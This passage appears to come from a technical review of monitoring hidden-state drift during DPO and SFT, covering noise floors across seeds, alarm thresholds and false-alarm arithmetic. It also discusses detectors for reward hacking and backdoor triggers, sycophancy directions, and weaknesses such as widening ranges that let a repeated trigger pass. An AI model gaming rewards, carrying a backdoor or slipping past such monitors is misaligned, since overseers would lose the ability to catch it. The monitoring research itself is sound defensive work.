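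The second reading needs only the hidden states. For 750 prompts, five layers and a width of 4,096, these take up about 31 megabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with 14 gigabytes for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the weights from all 74 main checkpoints would take about a terabyte, but it would let researchers test new prompts and patch activations later. They should also record the log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected answers and the behaviour of interest at each of these checkpoints, to see which changed first.

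## How much change is ordinary for a run

Training the same model twice on the same data produces two different models. If DPO moves a model's hidden states by 10 per cent, we can't call that unusual until we know how far other runs of the same recipe move them. The range of readings across such runs is the noise floor, and few of the studies described so far measured it.

### Repeating the same recipe

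Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured the noise floor for several kinds of training on Qwen3 1.7B. They trained multiple copies of the model to write function calls (commands for other software), then compared each copy's distance from the starting model with the distances between the copies.

Their main measure uses a sparse dictionary to break hidden states at layers 14 and 22 into features. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each layer, that were most strongly active together on 500 passages of general text. The distance between two models is 1 minus the fraction of all listed pairs that appear on both lists. If two lists share 9,800 pairs, the distance is 1 − 9,800/10,200, or 0.039.

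| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from starting model | Runs farther from the start than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.030–0.039 | 0.057–0.064 | 20 of 20 |
| SFT of all weights, 29 steps | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
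| DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |

The change from SFT was clearly above its noise floor, but the DPO models were about as far from one another as from the starting model. Other measures gave a similar result. After 29 steps, the change was distinguishable from noise in two of the four DPO runs when measured by the distance between hidden states at layer 22, and in none when measured by CKA. It was distinguishable in every SFT run on both measures.

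DPO may have changed the model even when a run is no further from its starting checkpoint than from another run. Suppose each run moves the hidden states by a shared vector of length m plus its own vector of length e, which is perpendicular to the shared vector and to the other runs' own vectors. The squared distance from the start is then m² + e², and the squared distance between two runs is 2e². If both distances are 10 per cent, m is about 7 per cent, so half of the squared change is common to all runs. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a reading inside the ordinary range as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

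These DPO runs were also very small. They used 398 preference pairs and a tenth of the SFT runs' learning rate, and they started from a pretrained model without SFT. A full-scale DPO stage could stand out much more clearly.

### Sources of variation

Several things differ between ordinary runs, and each needs its own test.

| Source | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Random start of the LoRA adapter | Change its seed and keep the data order fixed |
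| Data order | Shuffle the data differently and keep the starting weights fixed |
| Rounding during training | Repeat a run with every seed fixed |
| Hardware used for measurement | Measure one checkpoint on each type of GPU |
| Sample of prompts | Measure the same two checkpoints on separate sets of prompts |
| Learning rate and β | Train at neighbouring values, with several seeds at each |
| LoRA or full training | Repeat each with several seeds |

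The safest way to find the overall noise floor is to vary everything at once that would vary in a new run, because the separate estimates do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, in pretraining runs of a 300-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Independent effects would have combined to about 0.0105.

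Leaving out one source of variation can change whether a run looks unusual. The DPO runs in the table above were all trained on the data in the same order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the data separately for each of four new 29-step runs, the standard deviation of the distances between runs rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and no run looked unusual.

Fixing every seed does not remove the variation either. Two DPO runs with the same seed and the same batches matched exactly for five steps and then diverged, presumably because the GPU does not always add numbers in the same order, which affects rounding.

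Hardware can also affect the measurement after training has finished. When Chen and colleagues measured the same starting model on two types of GPU, the results differed by 0.037, as much as any DPO run in the table had moved. They had originally measured the starting model on one type and many of the trained models on the other. With those measurements, the number of DPO runs that stood out rose from none to two to all four as training went from 12 to 29 to 60 steps, so the effect seemed to grow with training. On a single type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim that the effect grew.

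The hardware result also suggests a weakness in their measure. Even a slight disturbance may make feature pairs near the cut-off of 10,000 swap places, which could produce a distance of about 0.03. This would explain why the DPO models seemed to move no further between 12 and 60 steps. Relative drift has no such cut-off, and hardware may affect it much less.

With the same data, steps and learning rate, the distances between SFT runs, which set the noise floor, were about three times larger when all the weights were trainable than with LoRA. The distance from the starting model was about five times larger, so full training was easier to detect despite the higher noise.

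Each measure also needs its own range of ordinary variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA SFT to teach a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, its accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a wider spread than any difference they had found between recipes. Yet the typical length of its reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words.

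It is unclear whether results generally vary more between runs with DPO or with SFT. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which repeated its training with three seeds on three models, DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives the standard deviation of DPO's score on grade-school mathematics as 0.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.01 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and suggests that larger models may be less stable. But the 2.01 figure comes from only two runs. Both figures were calculated with a formula that underestimates the spread in small samples, and the usual correction raises them to 0.75 and 2.84.

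If the SFT stage also varies between runs, each DPO model should be compared with the SFT model it started from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this for five seeds and reports a mean gain from DPO much larger than the spread across seeds. Comparing the SFT mean with the DPO mean would give the same mean gain, but the spread would include variation from both stages.

### Why subsamples of prompts do not count as runs

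Measuring drift on many random subsets of the prompts from one run is not enough to estimate the noise floor. Every subset uses the same two checkpoints, so the differences between readings cannot include anything that would have changed if training had gone differently.

Suppose average drift varies between ordinary runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and drift on individual prompts within a run varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is 20/√100 = 2 points, and the total standard deviation is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error falls to 0.2 points, but the total is still 3.0. Comparing only subsets of prompts would miss the variation between runs and make the measurement seem ten times more precise.

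The spread between overlapping subsets of prompts understates even the sampling error. If we draw repeated subsets of 400 from a pool of 500 prompts, any two share 320 on average, and the standard deviation of the subset averages is only half the sampling error of the full pool's average. Using separate sets of prompts avoids this problem, as does resampling the 500 prompts with replacement if the measure is a simple average.

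Error bars on benchmark scores have the same limitation. For a 1,000-question test like the one Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, the usual margin is about 3.4 points either way. This margin accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of seed, and their weakest run scored 7.5 points below the next one.

The type of prompt also affects the noise floor. Chen and colleagues compared six GRPO runs on general text and on prompts from the function-calling task. On the task prompts, a change had to be about 25 times larger to be distinguishable from the variation between runs, and even the change from SFT fell below that threshold. Prompts close to the training data may show more drift, but they can also show more variation between runs.

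### Pollanen's β sweep

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) trained Mistral 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the pretrained model and used rank-8 LoRA for 200 steps, with four examples per step. Pollanen scored five abilities, including logic, correct formatting and resistance to false claims. A positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, after adjusting for length.

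At β = 0.006, Pollanen repeated the training with five seeds. The variance between seeds was far larger in Mistral than in LLaMA-2.

| Ability | Variance in Mistral | Variance in LLaMA-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.016 | 0.0006 | 27 |
| Formatting | 0.015 | 0.00001 | 1,751 |
| Resistance to false claims | 0.783 | 0.0003 | 2,259 |

Variance is in squared units, so the typical differences between seeds were about 5 to 48 times larger in Mistral than in LLaMA-2. The ratios are high partly because LLaMA-2 hardly varied. Even so, a limit calibrated on LLaMA-2 would flag nearly every ordinary Mistral run.

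Pollanen's main finding for Mistral is that its logic score became positive only in a narrow band of β values around 0.01. The main sweep used one seed, and its highest logic score was +0.16. The standard deviation between seeds at β = 0.006 was 0.13, so the band could largely be noise. However, the average logic score over five seeds at β = 0.01 was also positive, at +0.29. A single run can be very misleading, as the score for resisting false claims at β = 0.01 was +1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 over the five seeds.

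In LLaMA-2, the preference margin (how strongly the model favours chosen answers over rejected ones) had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score across the 13 values of β. Selecting the model with the largest margin would therefore have selected one that was relatively poor at logic. The correlation in Mistral was +0.27, so the negative relationship is not general.

Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. One set of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second. The second set also scored lower on formatting (−1.02, against −0.76) and on resistance to false claims (−1.71, against −0.75), though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β causes losses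 that remain after β is lowered. However, the second set also trained for twice as many steps, so the extra training could have caused the losses. A third set trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations.

The evidence is also limited because each ability has only two to four test items, the runs were short, and all of them used LoRA. Pollanen didn't measure hidden states, so the sweep doesn't show that the noise floor for hidden states varies in the same way.

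Pollanen interprets a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Pollanen's interpretation has some basis, because the gradient includes a factor of β. But Pollanen trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels most of a constant factor.

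A larger β also makes the gradient fade sooner. When the gap between the two log-ratios is 20, the weight on a preference pair is σ(−0.2) = 0.45 with β at 0.01 and σ(−2) = 0.12 with β at 0.1. The models trained at high β may therefore have moved less. Measuring each model's distance from its reference model would show whether they did.

### Whether a noise floor carries over

Developers often have to change the training settings when they move to a new model or dataset. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the worst. DPO with the best settings gained 176 points over SFT, while the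 worst left the model below its SFT starting point.

They ranked the same nine combinations of settings on every model by the quality of its conversations. The rankings for the two smallest models agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, and those for the three largest had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. But every correlation between a small model and a large one was negative, so settings that ranked high on a small model tended to rank lower on a large one.

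Changing the preference data had a similar effect. Mahadik and colleagues took the combination that did best of the nine on Olmo 3's preference data and applied it to another dataset, UltraFeedback. There it was still the best of the nine on the smallest model, but the worst on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

They trained only one seed for each combination, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of these reversals. They also measured performance, not hidden states. Still, if good settings depend on the model and data, a new project will probably use a different recipe. The β sweep and the full-training results both suggest that the noise floor can change with the recipe. Until someone shows that a noise floor carries over from one recipe to another, researchers should measure it again after any change to the model, dataset, learning rate, β or number of trainable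 weights.

### How many runs a limit needs

Suppose we repeat an ordinary recipe n times, take one reading from each run and set the limit at the highest reading. If the next run is also ordinary, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest reading, so the new run has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the limit, assuming no ties. This holds for any distribution of readings, provided that no run is more likely than another to give a high or low one.

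The probability is an average over the limits we might have got from different sets of runs. Some sets give a limit that is too low, and the last column shows how often the limit would flag more than 10 per cent of future ordinary runs.

| Ordinary runs used | Chance that the next ordinary run exceeds the limit | Chance of a limit that flags over 10% of ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% |
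| 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.003% |

To be 95 per cent confident that a limit flags no more than 5 per cent of ordinary runs, we would need 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. These figures assume one reading per run, and a monitor that checks many layers and checkpoints has more chances to raise a false alarm.

A common shortcut is to set the limit at two standard deviations above the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution and we know its true mean and standard deviation, about 2.3 per cent of ordinary runs exceed that limit. If we estimate both from three runs, the next run exceeds it about 11 per cent of the time. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three accuracy scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

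Counting pairs of runs does not help, because four runs give six distances but each run appears in three of them. Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting model were just like another run, all four trained models could still stand out from those six distances with a probability of up to 1/5, however large the gap. With 20 runs, the limit is 1/21, which is why they extended their SFT experiment.

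Comparing two recipes can take fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved further than all four DPO runs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate the highest four from the lowest four, so the probability of a complete separation in either direction by chance is 1/35. This shows that the recipes differ in how far they move the model, but not that either moved it by an unusual amount.

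Detecting a small difference between the average results of two recipes takes many more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference requires about 11 seeds per recipe, and the same chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference requires about 40.

Published models may not be comparable with ordinary reruns because developers often choose the best of several runs. In *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, SFT scores varied noticeably with the seed, and the team kept the best single run at each model size. To estimate the noise floor, researchers should include every completed run.

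### When only one run is affordable

Even with one run, measuring the checkpoints on separate sets of prompts and on a second type of GPU takes little extra work. This gives the measurement error, though not the variation between runs. Any apparent change smaller than the measurement error needs no further explanation.

For some purposes, variation across the last few checkpoints of a run can roughly substitute for variation between runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, pretrained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most over the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary most between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoint variation can therefore help in choosing a stable measure. But a high R² doesn't mean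 that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and nobody has shown the same relationship for hidden states during DPO. DPO runs also often end with a learning rate close to zero, so their last checkpoints may be almost identical even if another seed would have produced a quite different model.

When compute is limited, it is better to repeat only the beginning of the run. The main DPO runs by Mahadik and colleagues lasted about 2,030 steps. Repeating the first 200 steps with 19 other seeds would take 3,800 steps, less than two full runs, and would give a 5 per cent limit for a reading at step 200. The short runs must use the full run's learning-rate schedule and stop early, because compressing the schedule would change the training recipe. Their limit would not apply to later checkpoints, where runs may have moved further apart.

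Public models can provide only a rough comparison. Chen and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B's SFT and DPO models were 0.204 apart on the feature-pair measure. Two reinforcement-learning models trained from that DPO model were only 0.097 apart, which suggests that the DPO stage made a substantial change. But those two models came from different algorithms, and neither was a repeat of DPO. Even with two true repeats, the probability of a chance result could not fall below 1/3, so researchers can report how far a single DPO checkpoint moved, but not that it moved unusually far.

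## What an alarm threshold would need

An alarm turns a reading into a decision, such as testing a checkpoint more closely or pausing the run. To decide what to do when a run's readings lie outside the noise floor, we need to know how such readings relate to the model's behaviour.

### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest rule flags any checkpoint whose hidden states have drifted more than a fixed distance, such as 20 per cent, from the SFT model. This fails because the same distance means different things at different layers and on different prompts. Wu's single-adapter model would be under the 20 per cent limit at layer 1 and over it at layer 36. More drift does not reliably mean a worse model either, since accuracy on mathematics rose with Wu's merged adapters despite their large drift.

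Fixed limits work better when the correct amount of change is zero. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) uses a limit of 0.05 nats per token to decide whether a compressed copy of a model is accurate enough to generate answers for training. The copy should give the same probabilities as the original, so any divergence is an error. A copy with 8-bit weights and activations diverged by 0.0055 and passed. Another, which stored its attention cache in 8 bits, diverged by 7.61 and failed. Preference optimisation is supposed to change the model, so the correct amount of change isn't zero.

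The second kind of threshold flags a run whose readings fall outside the noise floor, which is the variation among repeats of the same recipe. This removes the problem of units, but a flagged run may be unusually good. The threshold can also miss harm that the recipe causes every time. Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. If the preference data caused this, repeat runs would show the same increase, and the threshold would not flag the accompanying readings.

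The third kind is a limit calibrated on runs with known outcomes. Researchers decide which behaviour makes a run bad, collect readings from good and bad runs, and choose the limit that best separates the two. Only this kind comes with a hit rate (the share of bad runs it flags) and a false-alarm rate (the share of good runs it flags).

| Threshold | What researchers need to set it | What a reading above it means |
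|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | A number chosen in advance | The hidden states moved at least that far |
| Departure from the noise floor | Repeated ordinary runs | The run moved further than its recipe usually does |
| Calibrated on outcomes | Good and bad runs, judged by behaviour | Such readings were more common in bad runs than in good ones |

Calibrating an alarm threshold requires bad runs, which are scarce. If a monitor catches ten out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its hit rate extends down to 69 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is above 90 per cent, we would need 29 bad runs without a miss. A single failure, such as the collapsed ORPO run, provides only one calibration point. The bad runs also have to resemble future failures. A threshold calibrated on runs that collapsed because the learning rate was too high may not detect a model that has become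 sycophantic.

### Whether more change means a worse model

If harm always grew with drift, a calibrated limit would be easy to set. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found a less simple relationship in reward models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict preferences, using labels from the weaker Llama 3.2 1B, and penalised movement away from the pretrained model:

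$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean squared change in the answer's hidden states}$$

The strongest penalty (λ = 0.01) kept the hidden states closest to the pretrained model's, but accuracy was highest with the weakest penalty tested (λ = 0.0001), which allowed more drift. Removing the penalty generally increased drift further and lowered accuracy. The table compares the weakest penalty with no penalty for models trained on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset.

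| Test data | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 71.8% |

The most restrained model would have passed an upper limit on drift, although it was less accurate than one that drifted further. These were finished models trained with different penalties, so the result does not show how accuracy changes with drift during one run. Drift was not the only problem, since Qwen3 8B, trained on the same dataset, scored below its weak teacher on Anthropic's data at every penalty strength. Le and colleagues suggest that the two datasets reward different things.

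*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link using a more specific measurement. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its 26 expert layers, a router sends each token to six of 64 small networks called experts. Pretraining included load balancing, which adjusts the router so that all experts get a similar share of the tokens. The team ran DPO once with load balancing and once without it, and compared the routing after each run with that of the SFT model.

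| | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose top expert changed | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap between old and new sets of six experts | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy compared with SFT | Lower | Average of 12 benchmarks rose from 71.6 to 72.7 |

The accuracy loss therefore occurred in the run with load balancing on, which also had the larger change in routing. Liu and colleagues do not give the size of the loss. Any limit between 5 and 54 per cent would have separated these two runs, but we would need more runs to choose a limit within that range. Load balancing itself also moves tokens between experts, so a measure of routing change may mainly detect that setting and might miss a harmful preference dataset. Abilities can also decline when routing changes little. With load balancing off, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.5 to 77.1.

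Verma proposes that the direction of a representation change predicts a model's ability better than the size of the change. The evidence comes mainly from two ways of stabilising reinforcement learning in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Freezing the router shifted the residual stream inward relative to the base model, and validation accuracy reached 0.555. A method that kept the router active shifted it outward, and accuracy reached 0.650. But in that second run the shift went from +0.059 (outward) at step 100 to −0.086 (inward) at step 125 while accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better state. An alarm on inward movement would have interrupted this better run. The rule is still a hypothesis, because it rests mainly on two runs and Verma explained the reversal only afterwards.

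Large harm can also occur when the measured change is modest. When Verma trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its accuracy on AIME competition problems fell from 45.8 to 22.2 per cent. A LoRA run kept accuracy at 46.7 per cent. The divergence of attention patterns from the base model was only 2.1 times higher in the first run than in the LoRA run, and the first run had also trained for twice as many steps. A third run, with all the weights trainable and 8-bit arithmetic, had almost the same divergence as the first but scored 35.0 per cent. All three scored 100 per cent on a small general-knowledge test, so an easy behavioural check would have missed the damage too.

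### Detectors built for one kind of failure

Some detectors target a particular failure rather than change in general, such as reward over-optimisation (also called reward hacking), in which a model learns to get high scores from a reward model without giving better answers. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each answer into a vector that keeps only what predicts the preference. Over-optimised answers tended to lie far from the SFT model's answers in this compressed space.

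The original detector groups the trained model's answers into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT answer. It multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds the results. Doubling the number of answers would roughly double the total, so an alarm threshold would apply only to the sample size it was set for.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this with a statistical test based on the Mahalanobis distance:

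$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here, s is the compressed vector for an answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for SFT answers. The distance measures movement relative to how much SFT answers normally vary. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. Moving an answer by 1 from the mean gives a distance of 0.1 on the first axis and 10 on the second, although relative drift would be the same for both moves.

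If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each distance can be converted to a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag answers with a p-value below 0.01, which in two dimensions means a distance above 3.03. They measure the whole model by the share of answers flagged, and propose using this share to choose training settings and to stop runs early. Across 15 datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the answers that GPT-4 judged to be reward-hacked had much larger distances than the rest.

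If the normal distribution fits, the 1 per cent cut-off should falsely flag about 1 per cent of new SFT answers. The false-alarm rate for healthy runs may be higher, because preference optimisation may also move good answers away from the SFT distribution. The detector also uses the reward model's internal vectors, not the hidden states of the model being trained. DPO has no separate reward model, so someone monitoring a DPO run would have to train one. An ordinary reward model may not be enough, since *InfoRM* reports only weak correlations between outliers and over-optimised answers in models without the bottleneck.

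Error rates are available for a detector of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model drop its safety training. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take two matrices from each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. They then measure the cosine between each token's hidden state and each direction. The lowest and highest values seen in ordinary conversations define the normal range for each direction, and any input that produces a value outside a range raises an alarm.

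Across nine backdoor setups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of inputs with the trigger and fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. It was less consistent for models that had been through "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge of a topic, detecting 36 to 95 per cent of questions about that topic. A backdoor trigger produces an unusual internal response on a few inputs, whereas a model that has become slightly more sycophantic may respond a little differently to many ordinary inputs. That change would be harder to catch with a range set on ordinary inputs.

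Zhong and Raghunathan also prove that, with t directions and n − 1 earlier inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. This bound comes from applying the 1/(n + 1) rule for the highest of n readings to both ends of every range. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound reaches 1 per cent only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower because many directions respond to the same inputs. Still, it is feasible to collect 256,000 conversations but not that many training runs, so a method that works for screening inputs may be impractical for screening runs.

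Their ranges also widen after every alarm to include the new value, so a repeated trigger may not raise an alarm the second time. If a training-run monitor did the same, its limits would widen to include slow drift. The limits for a training run should stay fixed until someone has reviewed the alarm.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are more directly suited to comparing checkpoints. Each is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, calculated from the difference between hidden states when the model shows the trait and when it does not. In their experiments, movement along a trait's direction during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly the model showed that trait afterwards. To build an alarm from this correlation, researchers would still have to choose a threshold and measure its errors on new runs.

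### When a direction goes stale

A monitor that relies on a direction from an early checkpoint can fail if the model later represents the same property differently. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO, using 200 mathematics questions and 200 factual questions with similar length distributions. For each layer of each model, Nabi subtracted the average hidden state for the factual questions from the average for the mathematics questions.

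The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 near layer 15. Yet probes fitted separately to each model distinguished the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00 (the probability that a random question from one group scores higher than one from the other). The groups were easy to tell apart, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.991. Nabi did not train the GRPO version, so the comparison includes the effects of any other training it received.

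A cosine of 0.45 does not mean that the old direction has stopped working. Let the two groups' averages in the new model be Δ standard deviations apart along the new direction, and let θ be the angle between the old and new directions. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread along both directions, the old direction's AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

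where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cosine of 0.453, this gives the following values.

| Separation between groups, Δ | AUROC of new direction | AUROC of old direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The same rotation barely affects a property that is very easy to read but ruins a detector for one that was only moderately clear.

A direction's alarm threshold can also stop separating harmful prompts from harmless ones even though its AUROC is unchanged. Suppose harmless prompts score about 0, harmful ones score about 10, and the alarm sounds above 5. If DPO adds the same vector to every hidden state and raises all the scores by 6, the harmful prompts still score higher, but nearly every harmless prompt now sets off the alarm.

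How soon a direction goes stale depends on the property and the training stage. The harmfulness direction in Olmo 3 7B rotated mostly before DPO, so a direction for monitoring DPO is better fitted on the SFT checkpoint than on the base model. Scoring the old direction and a newly fitted one on the same held-out prompts at each later checkpoint shows whether the old one has gone stale. The old direction is worth keeping alongside the new one, because a direction refitted at each checkpoint follows the change and cannot measure how far the model has moved from its starting point.

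### What to record, and how often

Verma lists seven readings for reinforcement learning runs in which a program checks the answers. Taking them on this schedule added about 9 per cent to the cost of a run.

| Reading | How often | Problem it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of output probabilities from the base model on neutral text | Every 25 to 50 steps | General change in behaviour |
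| Shift of the residual stream at each layer | Every checkpoint | Change in where representations are heading |
| How evenly each layer spreads tokens over its experts | Every checkpoint | Router collapse |
| Predictions read from intermediate layers | After the run | Change in where a prediction forms |
| Attention patterns | Selected checkpoints | Clues to the cause of a change |
| Effective sample size and share of clipped updates | Every update | Training on outdated answers |
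| Size of weight changes | After the run | Mistaken claims about which weights changed |

The list pairs each reading with a problem but gives no numerical limits. Verma recommends comparing runs only at the same step and not treating readings from different datasets or reward functions as equivalent. The book lists an automatic alarm for when reward rises while accuracy falls as an open problem.

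Some items do not apply to DPO. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so outdated answers are not a concern, and most of the models discussed here have no experts. The log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected answers would be a useful replacement for these items. A first reading at step 25 could miss an early burst of change, so checkpoints need to be closer together at the beginning of a run.

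A rule based on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's output probabilities are, stopped one of Verma's runs too early, at around step 50, when validation accuracy was 0.586. After the run resumed, accuracy rose to 0.653 by step 70. Verma now recommends stopping rules based on validation accuracy once the method for stabilising training has been shown to work.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

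A monitor that takes five measures at 32 layers and 20 checkpoints produces 3,200 readings per run. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, an ordinary run will produce 32 false alarms on average. Correlation between readings doesn't change this average, but it means some runs will have few false alarms and others hundreds.

One remedy is to raise each limit. If each reading has a false-alarm rate of 0.01/3,200, or about 3 in a million, the chance of any false alarm in a run stays below 1 per cent. But if we set each limit at the highest reading from a set of ordinary runs, we would need about 320,000 runs to reach that rate.

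Reducing each run to one score is more practical. From one set of ordinary runs, we calculate the median and spread of every reading at its own layer and checkpoint. For each further run, we subtract the median from each reading, divide by the spread and keep the largest of the 3,200 absolute values. If we set the limit at the highest score from 19 further ordinary runs, a new ordinary run has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm across all its layers and checkpoints combined. The runs that set the medians and spreads must be separate from those that set the limit, because a run lies too close to a median calculated partly from its own readings.

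Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if bad runs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad runs and 5 per cent of the good ones. On average, it flags 45 bad runs and 47.5 good ones, so about 49 per cent of flagged runs are bad. The next table shows how this share varies when the monitor still flags 90 per cent of bad runs.

| Share of all runs that are bad | Flagged runs that are bad, 5% false-alarm rate | Flagged runs that are bad, 1% false-alarm rate |
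|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |

Published scores can hide this effect because many tests use equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Zhong and Raghunathan cite F1 scores from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in hidden states. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Detectors based on sparse dictionaries scored 0.70 on balanced data, but only 0.24 when 1 per cent of examples were positive.

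A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If a behavioural test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it also flags 40.5 of the 45 flagged bad runs but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 flagged good ones. About 94 per cent of the runs flagged by both tests are then bad, but requiring both flags means that 9.5 of the 50 bad runs are missed instead of 5. A second measure of the same hidden states would help much less, because it would tend to be wrong on the same runs.

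### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is an untested proposal. It assumes a DPO run on a 32-layer model, with five measures taken at 20 checkpoints. The hidden-state alarm triggers a closer look, but only a behavioural result can stop the run, because the evidence so far links hidden-state readings to outcomes in only a few runs.

Before training, the team chooses the behaviours it cares about and sets a limit for each. For example, it might pause the run if sycophantic agreement rises more than 5 percentage points above the SFT model's rate on 1,000 held-out prompts. It also completes 29 ordinary runs of the same recipe and checks their behaviour. It uses ten runs to calculate the median and spread of each reading, and the other 19 to set the alarm threshold for a run's largest score. A team that cannot complete this many runs can still record the readings and test behaviour on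 a schedule, but it should not claim a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Level | What triggers it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Routine | Score within its limit and behaviour within its limits | Continue training and the scheduled behavioural tests |
| 1: Check the reading | Score above its limit | Save the weights, then repeat the measurement on new prompts with the same type of GPU |
| 2: Test the model | Score still above its limit on the new prompts | Run all behavioural tests on this checkpoint and the last one at level 0; refit the probes; do not release the model until the tests are complete |
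| 3: Pause | Any behaviour beyond its limit, whatever the score | Confirm the result on new prompts, return to the last acceptable checkpoint and look for the cause in the data and settings |

The new prompts at level 1 must be of the same kind as the originals. The 19 ordinary runs also need scores on the new prompts, so that the second comparison has its own limit.

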